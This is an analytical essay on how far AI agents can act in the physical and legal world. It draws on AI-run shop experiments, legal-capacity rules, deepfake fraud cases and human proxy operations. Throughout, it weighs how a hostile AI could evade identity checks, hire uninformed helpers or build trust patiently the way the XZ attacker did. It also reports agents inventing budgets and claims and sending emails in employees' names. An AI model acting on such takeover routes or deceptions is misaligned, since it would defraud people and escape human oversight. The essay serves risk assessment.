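Andon Labs opened its café in the same month, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes how Mona read the lease and listed urgent tasks, such as registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. Within days, Mona had advertised jobs on LinkedIn and Indeed and turned down candidates it considered underqualified for specialty coffee. It hired two baristas and manages them over Slack.

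*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona also arranged the electricity and internet and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. Mona got a permit for outdoor seating through a police website that didn't require BankID, the Swedish digital identity. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona drew a sketch of the seating for the application without ever having seen the street, and that the police sent it back for revision.

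It also made some money by negotiating. One customer who wanted to give away coffee paid $952 for 300 vouchers, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The café took in about $4,659 in its first two weeks.

The ordering was much worse. Mona bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, and 120 eggs, though the kitchen had no stove. When the baristas told it they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery service. A barista came in at five in the morning on a day off because of one of these orders. Mona also wasted $106 on delivery by placing ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables in 48 hours.

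By mid-May the café had sold about $5,700 worth of goods and had less than $5,000 left of its budget of just over $21,000. Much of the spending was on one-off setup costs, so the early loss is weak evidence about whether the café can make a profit. The latest figures are more discouraging. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the model costs at least as much to run as the café takes in.

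### Where people signed, paid and stepped in

Andon Labs signed both leases, supplied the starting money and employs the shop's staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the company guarantees workers at Andon Market their pay and full legal protection, and that it says nobody's livelihood there depends on an AI's judgement alone. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius had no means of paying, so a person had to check every purchase. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agents out of trouble with customers.

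The decision to dismiss a worker at Andon Market in August 2026 looked like the AI's, but people shared in it. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna's own staff handbook required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna gave informal warnings and arranged extra training, but it took no formal action for months because it had lost track of the handbook.

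Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first proposed a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after the company gave it more guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The company says this is the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss has fired a human, but concedes that it "had to remind her to act."

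Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. In this case, human involvement made the AI stricter, because people talked it out of a milder penalty. A company that keeps people in the process as a safeguard may expect them to restrain the AI instead.

The same worker had tested how much Luna would tolerate. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, the worker announced a second trip to the store, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to look after the shop. After the dismissal, Luna quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified.

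### What caused the failures

If the limits view is right, an agent should run into trouble because it has no authority, because it isn't on the premises, or because people refuse to deal with it. Failures caused by forgetfulness wouldn't support the view, since a forgetful human would also run a shop badly.

The table sorts 23 failures that Anthropic, Andon Labs and journalists have described. Some could go in more than one row.

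| Main cause | Number | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | 5 | Unneeded napkins and gloves; ten orders in 48 hours; missed wholesaler deadlines; the lost handbook; no staff on opening day |
| Eagerness to please | 3 | Discounts and free goods; refunds and store credits; metal cubes sold below cost |
| Deception by customers | 2 | A false election result; the newsroom giveaway |
| Invention or poor judgement | 6 | The made-up payment account; false claims about a lease and orders; the Irn-Bru offer; an illegal onion contract; too many candles; the hasty replacement |
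| Lack of authority | 2 | An attempt to hire a guard; emails in employees' names |
| Absence from the premises | 4 | The eggs; the street sketch; the worker who ignored instructions; a misread photograph |
| Refusal or distrust | 1 | Suppliers who stopped replying |

Seven of the 23 failures are in the last three rows. Journalists and companies tend to report funny failures, such as the 3,000 gloves, more than dull ones, such as an unanswered email, so this share isn't a failure rate. Still, most of the known failures have little to do with working through text.

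Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, blames the café's ordering problems on Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. When old orders drop out of the window, Mona can no longer take them into account. An agent with the same weakness might buy the 2,000 metal housings twice. When Mona makes a mistake, it often sends suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY", and a workshop that received a few of those might be slower to help the next time. Giving the agent a reliable list of past orders might prevent these problems, but giving it a body wouldn't.

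Agents that are eager to please or gullible are open to persuasion. In the second phase of Project Vend, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted to call the AI chief executive "Big Dawg", then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague named Mihir. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to take back control. Another employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and the AI chief executive were both ready to go ahead until somebody told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

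These failures don't directly support the limits view, because a human clerk who believed every customer would lose money in person too. But they matter for the housings order, where the sales manager might claim that another buyer has offered $25 apiece. An agent as trusting as Claudius would pay more than it needed to, even if it wrote well.

### The seven that fit the limits view

Of the two failures in the authority row, Mona's was more serious. When a member of staff reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed down after a colleague pointed out that it had no authorisation to employ anyone. Mona sent emails to city regulators in the names of two employees, PYMNTS reports. It may have been trying to use a human's standing, but it could also have been confused about whose name to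 use.

Andon Labs had supplied most of the agents' authority before they started, so having only two failures does not show that authority is unimportant. Luna, for example, never had to apply for a lease or a bank account, so it could not fail to get one.

The agents' lack of physical presence caused more visible problems. Someone standing in the café would have noticed that it had no stove, and anyone who had seen the street could have drawn a better sketch. At Andon Market, Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to pick it up. The clerk told IEEE Spectrum, which Slashdot quotes, that Luna sometimes sends staff to check something in the back, and that they may ignore this to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. Staff would find it harder to ignore a manager standing next to them.

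Even so, Mona could have asked the baristas what equipment they had before ordering the eggs. A human managing the café from another city could have made the same mistake, though probably not after reading a list of the kitchen's equipment. Luna's absence also doesn't explain why it was slow to deal with the late worker, because it knew about the lateness and issued warnings for months.

There is very little evidence that people refused to deal with the AI agents. Luna's post mentions "vendors who ghost me", meaning suppliers who stop replying, but not how many did this or whether they knew they were dealing with an AI. Suppliers sometimes ignore emails from human shopkeepers too. The police returned Mona's sketch because it was wrong, and later granted the permit. Wholesalers opened accounts, painters and a muralist took the work, and people applied for the jobs.

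Some distrust may have gone unrecorded. A supplier who doesn't like dealing with an AI can ignore its message, and the agent may assume the supplier is busy. Luna didn't tell some job candidates that it was an AI, so their willingness to be interviewed doesn't show how they felt about an AI boss. Andon Labs could test for distrust by sending suppliers the same enquiries from an agent that says it is an AI, an agent that doesn't, and a human, then comparing how many replies each gets.

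### Publicity, cooperation and the company behind the agent

Publicity brought Andon Labs' businesses many of their early customers. The café drew an estimated 50 to 80 visitors a day in May, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026). By November it made fewer than ten sales on most days. Visits aren't the same as sales, and November is a poor time for outdoor seating in Stockholm, but the drop would be expected if people had come mainly to see the AI. The coffee vouchers and the pastry were together worth $1,269, over a quarter of the first fortnight's takings if Andon Labs counted them as revenue. The start-up that put its name on the pastry was probably paying for publicity.

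The early sales are therefore weak evidence that an AI can attract customers. The agents' dealings with suppliers are less open to this objection, because a bread wholesaler gains little from a café's fame unless the café orders bread. Fame also made the test harder in one way, because Anthropic's employees and the newspaper reporters tried to trick the agent for fun, which ordinary vending machine customers seldom do.

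People may also have cooperated because they knew about the experiment. This is a strong objection to the evidence from the first phase of Project Vend, where the customers worked for the AI's developer and the supplier was part of the test. It also applies to the shop's staff, who know that Andon Labs pays them regardless of what Luna thinks. One of them told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and described Luna as an AI with a checklist. The same employee still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

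The objection is weaker for the café's suppliers and the Stockholm police. Willison complains that they had never agreed to take part, and considers it unethical for such experiments to waste their time. But their lack of consent also makes the experiment better evidence, because they are unlikely to have been playing along.

Andon Labs has an interest in how people see these results. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, an investor's profile of the company, gives its aim as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". In September 2026 Andon Labs released Pion, a platform that lets other people hand their businesses over to AI agents. Stories of success would help sell Pion, though stories of failure bring visitors too. Journalists have visited the shop and confirmed parts of the company's account. But new cafés often struggle, and there was no matching café with a human manager and the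 same budget, so we can't tell how much of the loss was the AI's fault.

A human company also backed every agent, so these trials are a good model of an agent that buys housings for an established firm. Such an agent can evidently find suppliers, open accounts, hire people and deal with officials by message and telephone, and its worst problems are likely to be its own memory and judgement. The trials are a much poorer model of a hostile AI acting alone, which would have no founders to sign a lease, put $100,000 in the bank or remind it of a handbook it had written. The police website let Mona apply for outdoor tables without BankID, but an AI on its own would also need a way around identity checks to open a bank account, rent premises and pay staff.

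## Legal capacity, identity checks and synthetic faces

Banks and landlords check a customer's identity because they need to know who will answer for the customer's promises. In commerce, people use roles to work out whom they can sue, whom they should pay and whose promises are binding. When a purchasing manager signs an order for 2,000 metal housings, the workshop needn't know anything about the manager's character, because the order commits the company to pay even if the manager later resigns.

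Legal capacity is the ability to have rights and duties of one's own, such as owning property or owing a debt. Agency means acting for somebody else, the principal, who then gets the rights and owes the duties. An AI system has no legal capacity under American law. But it can do much of a human agent's work for a principal, and the law then usually treats it as the principal's tool.

### Software that makes contracts for somebody else

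American law has long allowed computer programs to form contracts. The law firm Proskauer notes that every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under the version in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two firms' programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program can also form a contract with a person, such as the workshop's sales manager. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that the act also makes purchases by AI shopping agents valid.

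Other countries can copy the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template that the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. The model law has no force until a country enacts it. According to the UN Information Service (2024), the commission meant it to cover contracts made with AI.

Suppose the buying agent orders 20,000 housings instead of 2,000. Under the UNCITRAL text, the order counts as the act of whoever uses the agent for that purpose, unless the two firms have agreed on another procedure. The company can't disown the order just because it was unexpected. An optional article makes an exception if the company couldn't reasonably have expected the order and the workshop knew, or should have known, this. A workshop that had quoted for 2,000 housings the day before would probably have to query the larger order.

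The same article might protect a company whose agent obeys an instruction that a supplier has hidden in a message, since the supplier knows that the company didn't expect this. But the article also requires that the company couldn't have expected it, which may be hard to show if the company already knew its agent fell for such tricks.

All these rules assume that a person or company is behind the software. If an AI orders housings on its own account, no person or company is using it to place the order, so the order may bind nobody. The workshop can protect itself by requiring payment in advance, but the AI can't sue if the housings arrive with holes in the wrong place.

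### What an AI cannot be in its own name

To pay first, the AI needs a bank account. American banks must collect a new customer's name, address, identification number and, for individuals, date of birth, and then verify the customer's identity. Since 2018, they have also had to identify, for most companies, anyone who owns at least a quarter of the business and one person who controls it. International standards against money laundering are similar. If a bank can't find anyone who owns or controls the company, it should identify the person in the most senior management post, so a company that an AI ran alone would have nobody to name.

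A cryptocurrency wallet requires only a secret key, so an AI could control one without anybody's permission. But many workshops want a card payment or bank transfer, and the exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into dollars usually check their customers' identities.

Other registrations also require a human. A company applying for the federal tax number that Protocase wants from buyers must name an individual as the responsible party. Delaware requires corporate directors to be human. Some licensing rules explicitly exclude software. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a Delaware law that took effect on 23 April 2026 bars any nonhuman entity from being licensed as a nurse, physician or physician assistant, or using those titles.

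The table shows roughly what an AI agent can do under American law.

| Act | For a company | On its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for quotes | Yes | Yes |
| Agree to a contract | Yes, and the company is bound | Doubtful, since no legal person is bound |
| Pay by card or bank transfer | Yes, from the company's account | Only from an account that somebody else opened |
| Own the housings | The company owns them | No |
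| Sue over faulty goods | It can prepare the company's claim | No |
| Serve as a corporate director | No | No |

Several states have passed or proposed laws to keep AI from gaining legal capacity. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, count at least four that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. According to Fox News, Utah's law stops courts and government bodies from recognising AI systems, land, plants or bodies of water as legal persons. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky state representative has proposed a law confirming that AI isn't a person and that nobody can use it to shield themselves from criminal liability.

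An Ohio bill would go further by banning companies from appointing an AI to a management or staff role and banning marriage to an AI, according to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025). The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* showed the bill still in committee in April 2026.

AI systems don't have legal personhood, so a ban on it would mostly leave things as they are. Ohio's ban on management roles could affect businesses like the shop and café that Andon Labs put under AI managers. But a company could appoint a human manager who approved whatever the AI recommended. That person could be held responsible without necessarily having made the decisions.

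### Companies run by software

A company is a legal person, so it could supply most of what an AI lacks. In the 2010s the law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone might set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members.

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) cites a 2023 essay that Nay co-wrote, which argued that the laws of several states don't clearly prevent an AI from operating a company alone. A court might still reject the arrangement, and a bank would still want the name of a person in control.

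John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, want the state to test a new kind of business called the artificial intelligence company (AIC). An AI agent would manage it from day to day, and the company could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Delaware's choice matters because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have registered there (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). On 19 November 2026 the proposal was still a draft, and nobody had introduced it in the legislature.

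The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would require each AIC to have exactly one owner, which can be a person or an ordinary Delaware company but not another AIC. The owner must keep the AIC adequately funded and be able to shut the AI down. If the AIC loses its AI manager, the owner must run the business until it appoints a new one, which it must do within 30 days. The AIC also needs a registered agent, a firm that accepts lawsuits and official letters for it. That firm must have a Delaware office with somebody generally present during business hours, and it can't operate only by remote communication.

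Before buying the housings, an AIC would have to tell the workshop that it was part of a temporary test, that Delaware didn't endorse it, when the test would end and where to complain. A cautious owner would then probably ask for payment in advance. The workshop would also have to be a company or other organisation, because the draft doesn't allow tests with individuals.

Courts often need to decide what a defendant knew or intended, which is hard if the defendant acted through software. The draft presumes that the AI knows anything it can derive from its training and intended any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen.

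Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that prohibition would fail and AI-run businesses would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. A legal identity would give people who were harmed someone to claim against. Both have an interest in the plan. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework. Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year in corporate taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

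Critics object mainly to the protection for owners. If an AIC has enough capital, its owner generally doesn't have to pay its debts. The exceptions are fraud, wilful lawbreaking, and business that the owner knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. TechSpot reports that the law professor Andrew Baker considers this protection too generous. The chairman of the House Oversight Committee has asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan.

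*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises Claudio Zucca's version of the objection, which starts from how cheap these companies would be to create. Suppose an owner puts $100,000 behind one AI-run company, and a faulty product does $60,000 of damage. The victims can recover all of it. If the owner instead splits the business among ten companies with $10,000 each, the victims may recover only $10,000. The ten companies would probably also run on the same model, so a single defect could make them all fail at once.

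Zucca's objection applies more to a permanent law than to Delaware's trial, where a committee must approve each test and can consider how much capital backs it. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the committee does this, because the draft exempts applicants' records from the state's freedom of information law. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test.

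A bolder bill, which President Javier Milei sent to Argentina's Senate in May 2026, would create "non-human corporations" that could sign contracts and hold assets without human shareholders, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that even the most autonomous type would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the obligations the corporation takes on when it is formed.

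Hoel and Aguirre fear that companies without humans would gradually take power away from people. They want AI systems to be registered and controlled by natural persons, and their decisions to be readable in court. Delaware's draft already includes some of these safeguards, since it requires an owner and a record of everything the AI does. It does less to ensure human control, because the owner could be another company whose managers rarely look at the record.

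A hostile AI would gain little by becoming an AIC. It would have to give officials the name of its owner, keep a log of its actions and operate under a committee that could dissolve it. The proposals would help such an AI more if a later law no longer required an owner, or if nobody enforced the owner's duties.

### Spending limits and signed permissions

Payment companies have given AI agents some authority without waiting for new laws. In April 2025 Mastercard and Visa each announced a system that lets an agent pay with a customer's card. The agent gets a token that stands in for the card number and works only within limits the customer has approved. Mastercard also requires agents to register before they can pay.

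Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records the customer's permission in digitally signed documents called mandates. If the customer is present, they approve the final basket and price. If they want the agent to buy something later, they sign a mandate with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. The seller and the payment company can then check that the purchase complies with the mandate. By October 2026, the password manager 1Password let agents sign in to websites without seeing the passwords, according to TechSpot.

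A mandate for the housings might allow the agent to spend up to $42,000 on 2,000 of them before 1 March. A workshop could find this more useful than a purchasing manager's business card, which doesn't show how much the manager may spend. But the agent could still use bad judgement within those limits, for example by buying housings whose lids don't close.

In all these systems, the authority comes from somebody who has a card or an account and has therefore usually passed a bank's identity checks, so an AI without a principal cannot get authority from them. Some platforms also want to know when a customer is software. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent was disguised as a person using an ordinary browser.

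### When the agent has a voice and a face

An agent that can speak and appear on screen has more ways to seem like a person with a role. Luna's phone interviews with job candidates showed that speech is already good enough for business. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found in 2025 that listeners judged a cloned voice to be the same person as the original about 80% of the time, and recognised an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. The study used recordings, so a long conversation might give listeners more chances to notice something odd.

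Live video is harder to fake because the lips, eyes and expression have to keep up with the conversation. But free software can replace one person's face with another's during a call, and by 2025 several companies were selling generated presenters that could hold a live conversation.

The best-known fraud by video call used simpler methods. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message that seemed to come from its chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam but then joined a video conference with what looked like the financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

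Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had made the video beforehand from existing footage. The people on screen mostly gave instructions and barely talked with the employee, so the case is poor evidence of how well a fake can converse. It is good evidence of what a face adds to text, because the written message had made the employee suspicious and seeing a few familiar faces was enough to overcome that suspicion.

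An AI that gives an invented purchasing manager a friendly face may get a warmer response from the workshop owner, but an invented manager can't bind any company to a contract. If the AI copies a real manager's face instead, it can appear to have that manager's authority, but anyone who phones the manager will discover the deception. The Arup fraudsters had to keep up their deception only until the money had gone, whereas an AI that wanted to build a factory would have to keep it up for years.

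### Call-backs, liveness checks and visits

The cheapest defence is a call-back, in which the employee hangs up and calls the supposed financial officer on a number the firm already has. This works because a fraudster usually doesn't control the number on file. It also favours people with a history, because a workshop can call an old customer on a number it has used for years, but has to find a number for a new customer that the customer didn't supply.

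Liveness checks test whether a living person is in front of the camera. The software may prompt someone to turn their head, or flash colours on the screen and check for the reflection on their skin. Fraudsters can feed generated video into the software in place of the camera feed, so liveness checks also try to detect this substitution. An honest AI agent should fail a liveness check however good its credentials are, because the check is meant to exclude anything that isn't a living person.

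Some organisations have gone back to meeting people face to face. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would bring back at least one round of in-person job interviews. It was worried mainly about candidates using AI to answer questions, rather than about fake faces.

In March 2025 the US Social Security Administration announced that many people who couldn't prove their identity online would have to visit an office instead of claiming benefits by phone. It dropped most of this plan within weeks, after complaints about the burden on elderly and disabled people. Under the revised plan, phone claimants would have to visit only if the agency's fraud checks flagged them. Visits are expensive, so organisations are likely to reserve them for suspicious or valuable cases.

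### Why better fakes make a visit worth more

Suppose a workshop is about to ship $40,000 worth of housings on credit to a new customer who claims to buy for a well-known company. The owner can hold a video call, and can also pay $600 to have somebody visit the customer's office. Let *f* be the share of such customers who are impostors and *q* the chance that an impostor passes the video call. If every genuine customer passes, the probability that a customer who has passed is an impostor is

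*fq* / (*fq* + 1 − *f*)

In an invented example, 5% of the customers are impostors. When fakes are poor and only one in ten gets through the call, a customer who has passed has about a 0.5% chance of being an impostor. The expected loss is then about $210, so a $600 visit isn't worth paying for. If nine in ten fakes get through and the share of impostors stays the same, the chance rises to about 4.5% and the expected loss to about $1,800, so the visit is worth paying for.

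The visitor only has to check whether the company is at that address and whether its staff know the person who placed the order. This doesn't require judging whether the customer is honest, which people do badly.

Convincing fakes therefore increase an AI's influence most while people still trust what they see on a call, because they add a voice and a face to its words. As people learn not to trust video calls, a call becomes little more convincing than an email, and they rely more on things that are hard to fake from a distance, such as a visit, a phone number they have used for years, or a digital signature from a company they know.

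People won't all adapt at the same speed. For some time, an AI that can contact a thousand workshops may still find one that will ship to anyone who shows a pleasant face on a call, without checking who they are.

An honest agent backed by an established company loses little from this change, because it can present the company's signed permission. An AI acting alone lacks such permission, and an honest human newcomer who works remotely may lack it too. Convincing fakes also give the local authorities in Lee's factory example a reason to insist on meeting the chief executive in person.

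## Acting through human intermediaries

If a planning officer insists on meeting the chief executive, an AI can hire someone for that role. That person can attend meetings, provide a valid signature and perhaps draw on an old friendship with a local councillor. Like someone who employs a builder while living abroad, the AI then has to get people to do what they agreed to without being there to check.

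### Four kinds of helper

How useful helpers are depends largely on why they help and how much they know.

| Helper | Example in the housings order | Why they might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Paid and informed | An inspector who knows what the housings are for and that an AI is buying them | The risk grows, or someone else pays more |
| Paid and uninformed | A courier who carries a sealed sample across town | The money doesn't come, or they work out the purpose |
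| Persuaded | An engineer who likes the product and checks the drawing for nothing | They lose interest or change their mind |
| Devoted | A user attached to the agent who visits the workshop because it asked | The AI changes or disappears |

These kinds of intermediaries overlap. Someone who believes in a cause may not know who is really asking for their help, and a paid helper may learn more as the job goes on.

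In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers AI agents that hire people through freelance websites, and argues that a hired person's criminal liability probably depends on what they knew. People who know they are committing a crime risk prison, so they will presumably want more money. A hostile AI therefore has a reason to keep its helpers ignorant, but ignorant helpers are less useful when something goes wrong. For example, a courier who doesn't know what the sample housing is for won't notice that its lid is missing.

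### Rallies organised from Russia

Several human operations run from abroad show how much people can do in a country without going there. In 2015 and 2016, staff of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media and organised political rallies in the United States. According to The Hill's *Mueller identified ‘dozens’ of US rallies organized by Russian troll farm*, the official investigation found dozens of these rallies. Attendance ranged from nobody to hundreds of people.

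The operatives could build a following and invite people to events with messages and adverts alone, but they needed local people for everything that happened on the street. Newsy reports that they persuaded Americans who didn't know who they were dealing with to coordinate events and speak to journalists. KETR, a Texas radio station, reports that an unsuspecting volunteer from Donald Trump's campaign supplied signs for one rally. Engadget's *Russia worked hard to recruit social media users to campaign for Trump* (2019) reports that someone else dressed as Santa Claus in a Trump mask.

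The IRA began creating the false accounts in early 2015, and the first known rally took place less than a year later, that November. Nobody exposed the rallies in time to stop them, and they continued after the 2016 election. Journalists were the first to report them, according to The Daily Beast's *Russian Trolls Had More Boots on the Ground Than We Knew*.

This is good evidence that strangers abroad can use text to get people to act. But the people who came to the rallies were mostly doing something they already liked, for a candidate or cause they already supported. Attending a rally is also legal and takes an afternoon, so we can infer little from this case about whether the same people would have done something dangerous, or kept it secret. Turnout was also small. The IRA's more successful rallies drew hundreds of people, while its Facebook posts reached 126 million Americans, though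 most of those posts weren't invitations.

### Remote workers and their American hosts

North Korea has used paid helpers for longer and riskier work. Its IT workers, often based in China or Russia, get remote jobs at American companies under stolen or borrowed identities, and much of their pay goes to the North Korean government. They can do most of the work online, but they need people in the United States to keep the employers' laptops at an American address, receive wages and sometimes appear in person.

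Christina Chapman, who lived in Arizona, did this from 2020 to 2023. The scheme involved 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). It began when a stranger on LinkedIn asked her to "be the U.S. face" of a company, according to Michigan Public's *Arizona woman to serve 8 years for identity theft scheme* (2025). Her lawyers said that she didn't understand at first how serious the scheme was, and that once she did, she kept working to help pay for her mother's cancer treatment. Investigators searched her home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops, and a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

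A similar scheme relied partly on personal contact. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved, including a former classmate, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Wang later managed at least five other helpers in the United States. The scheme ran from about 2021 until October 2024, when investigators searched eight places. It earned more than $5 million, of which six American helpers received nearly $700,000 in total, or about 14%.

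This contrast gives some support to the limits view. A message from a stranger was enough to recruit Chapman, who kept laptops at home, while the manager of the other scheme had an old acquaintance in it and met the organisers in person. But two cases can't establish a pattern, and Chapman's scheme earned more.

The North Korean cases show that money can keep people in a secret crime for years without much loyalty, so a hostile AI might not need the loyal co-conspirators that Timothy B. Lee doubted it could find. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 prosecutors charged two more Americans, who they say helped North Korean workers from 2019 to 2026. Investigators had raided more than 40 homes in Texas the month before.

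The raids show that the helpers are vulnerable to law enforcement. An FBI official said after Chapman's sentencing that even the North Korean government "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens". But the organisers can recruit new helpers. Researchers expected the Texas raids to disrupt the organisers only briefly, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*. The North Korean workers also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies, but generally failed.

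### Two years of good work on XZ

The attack on XZ Utils needed no local helper. XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files, included on many computers that run the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained it alone for years.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the attack to October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan emailed a small improvement to the program. More followed, and they still look harmless. Other correspondents, who were probably invented, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand over the project. By June 2022 Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already", and by the end of that year Jia Tan could change the program directly. In February 2024 Jia Tan added hidden code that would have let an attacker run commands on many of the computers that used the program.

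Jia Tan therefore gained both the trust and the role through text. Getting direct access took 14 months, and another 15 passed before anyone exposed the attack. On 28 March 2024, a developer named Andres Freund found the hidden code and warned the organisations that distribute Linux. Testing tools had begun reporting errors from it more than three weeks earlier. The attack was discovered through the software, after two years of emails had not revealed it. The code had reached some test versions of Linux, but LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reported soon afterwards that Freund had apparently caught it before anybody could use it.

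This case fits the patient strategy Holden Karnofsky described, in which an AI behaves well until people trust it with more. Jia Tan was useful to a tired volunteer who had said publicly that his resources were limited. An AI could do similar work for a hundred projects at once, which would be hard for a human team.

It also happened in an unusually favourable setting. Volunteers who write free software often never meet and judge each other by their code, so good written work can earn someone a position. At the metal workshop, by contrast, a customer who sends excellent emails for two years may get better terms, but the owner won't let them sign the workshop's cheques.

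The rally organisers mostly wanted their candidate to win, the laptop hosts wanted money and Collin wanted help with the program. None of these operations depended on devoted helpers, and what the helpers wanted is easier to supply by text than friendship is.

An AI acting alone might not do as well. The Russian and North Korean operations had paid staff and the backing, or at least the tolerance, of a government. The people who ran them could also meet a helper in person if they had to.

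### What AI agents have got people to do

AI agents have organised people on a much smaller scale. In AI Village, a public experiment where agents pursue goals over many weeks, four agents decided in spring 2025 to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* reports that 23 people came to the celebration in a San Francisco park on 18 June.

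The agents did the writing and publicity themselves. They made the slides, the sign-up form and the website, and they found a host, Larissa Schiavo, by asking on Twitter. But they failed to book a venue. They sent eight emails to venues in 26 days and began negotiating with one that cost $7,500, although they had no money. One agent had invented a budget and a mailing list of 93 people. All four agents then spent four days looking for the list, even though humans repeatedly told them it had never existed. In the end, the project's staff told them to choose a park.

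The event depended on Schiavo's initiative. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, she describes going to the park without confirmation from the agents, which a helper who did only what they told her might not have done. The slides had arrived at 6:08 for a 6:30 appointment, and the code that people were supposed to scan with their phones didn't work.

Newer agents organised another event in June 2026, with Schiavo assigned to help from the start. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, a summary written by an AI model, she signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and tested the equipment. More than 70 people had said they would come, but only 15 did.

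The agents also struggled to follow what was happening in the room. One took 69 seconds to respond to its first cue, and another went silent twice. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, one agent identified it as a utility knife, another as a piece of cloth and a third as a blank white rectangle.

People probably came to both events partly because AI agents had organised them, so attendance is a poor guide to how many would help with something dull. Curiosity about AI can't explain why hundreds of people turned up in Dublin in 2024 for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites this as a case of a language model moving a crowd "without even trying". The book's website is right that people will travel because of false text. But a person ran the website that listed the parade, and the visitors thought they were reading an ordinary event listing.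 Nobody then asked the crowd to do anything else, and most people would presumably have gone home if somebody had.

### Hiring strangers through RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, offers the most direct test of paid and uninformed help. Its early record looks thin. Of the 303 tasks that Mehta and Deshkumar studied, posters had marked 37 as completed, but 35 of those had no worker recorded. The site's front page advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but signing up doesn't mean a person has done any work.

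People do complete some of the jobs that AI agents hire them for. Semafor reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more. The job suited a stranger because it needed no explanation and anyone at the convention could see whether the beer had arrived.

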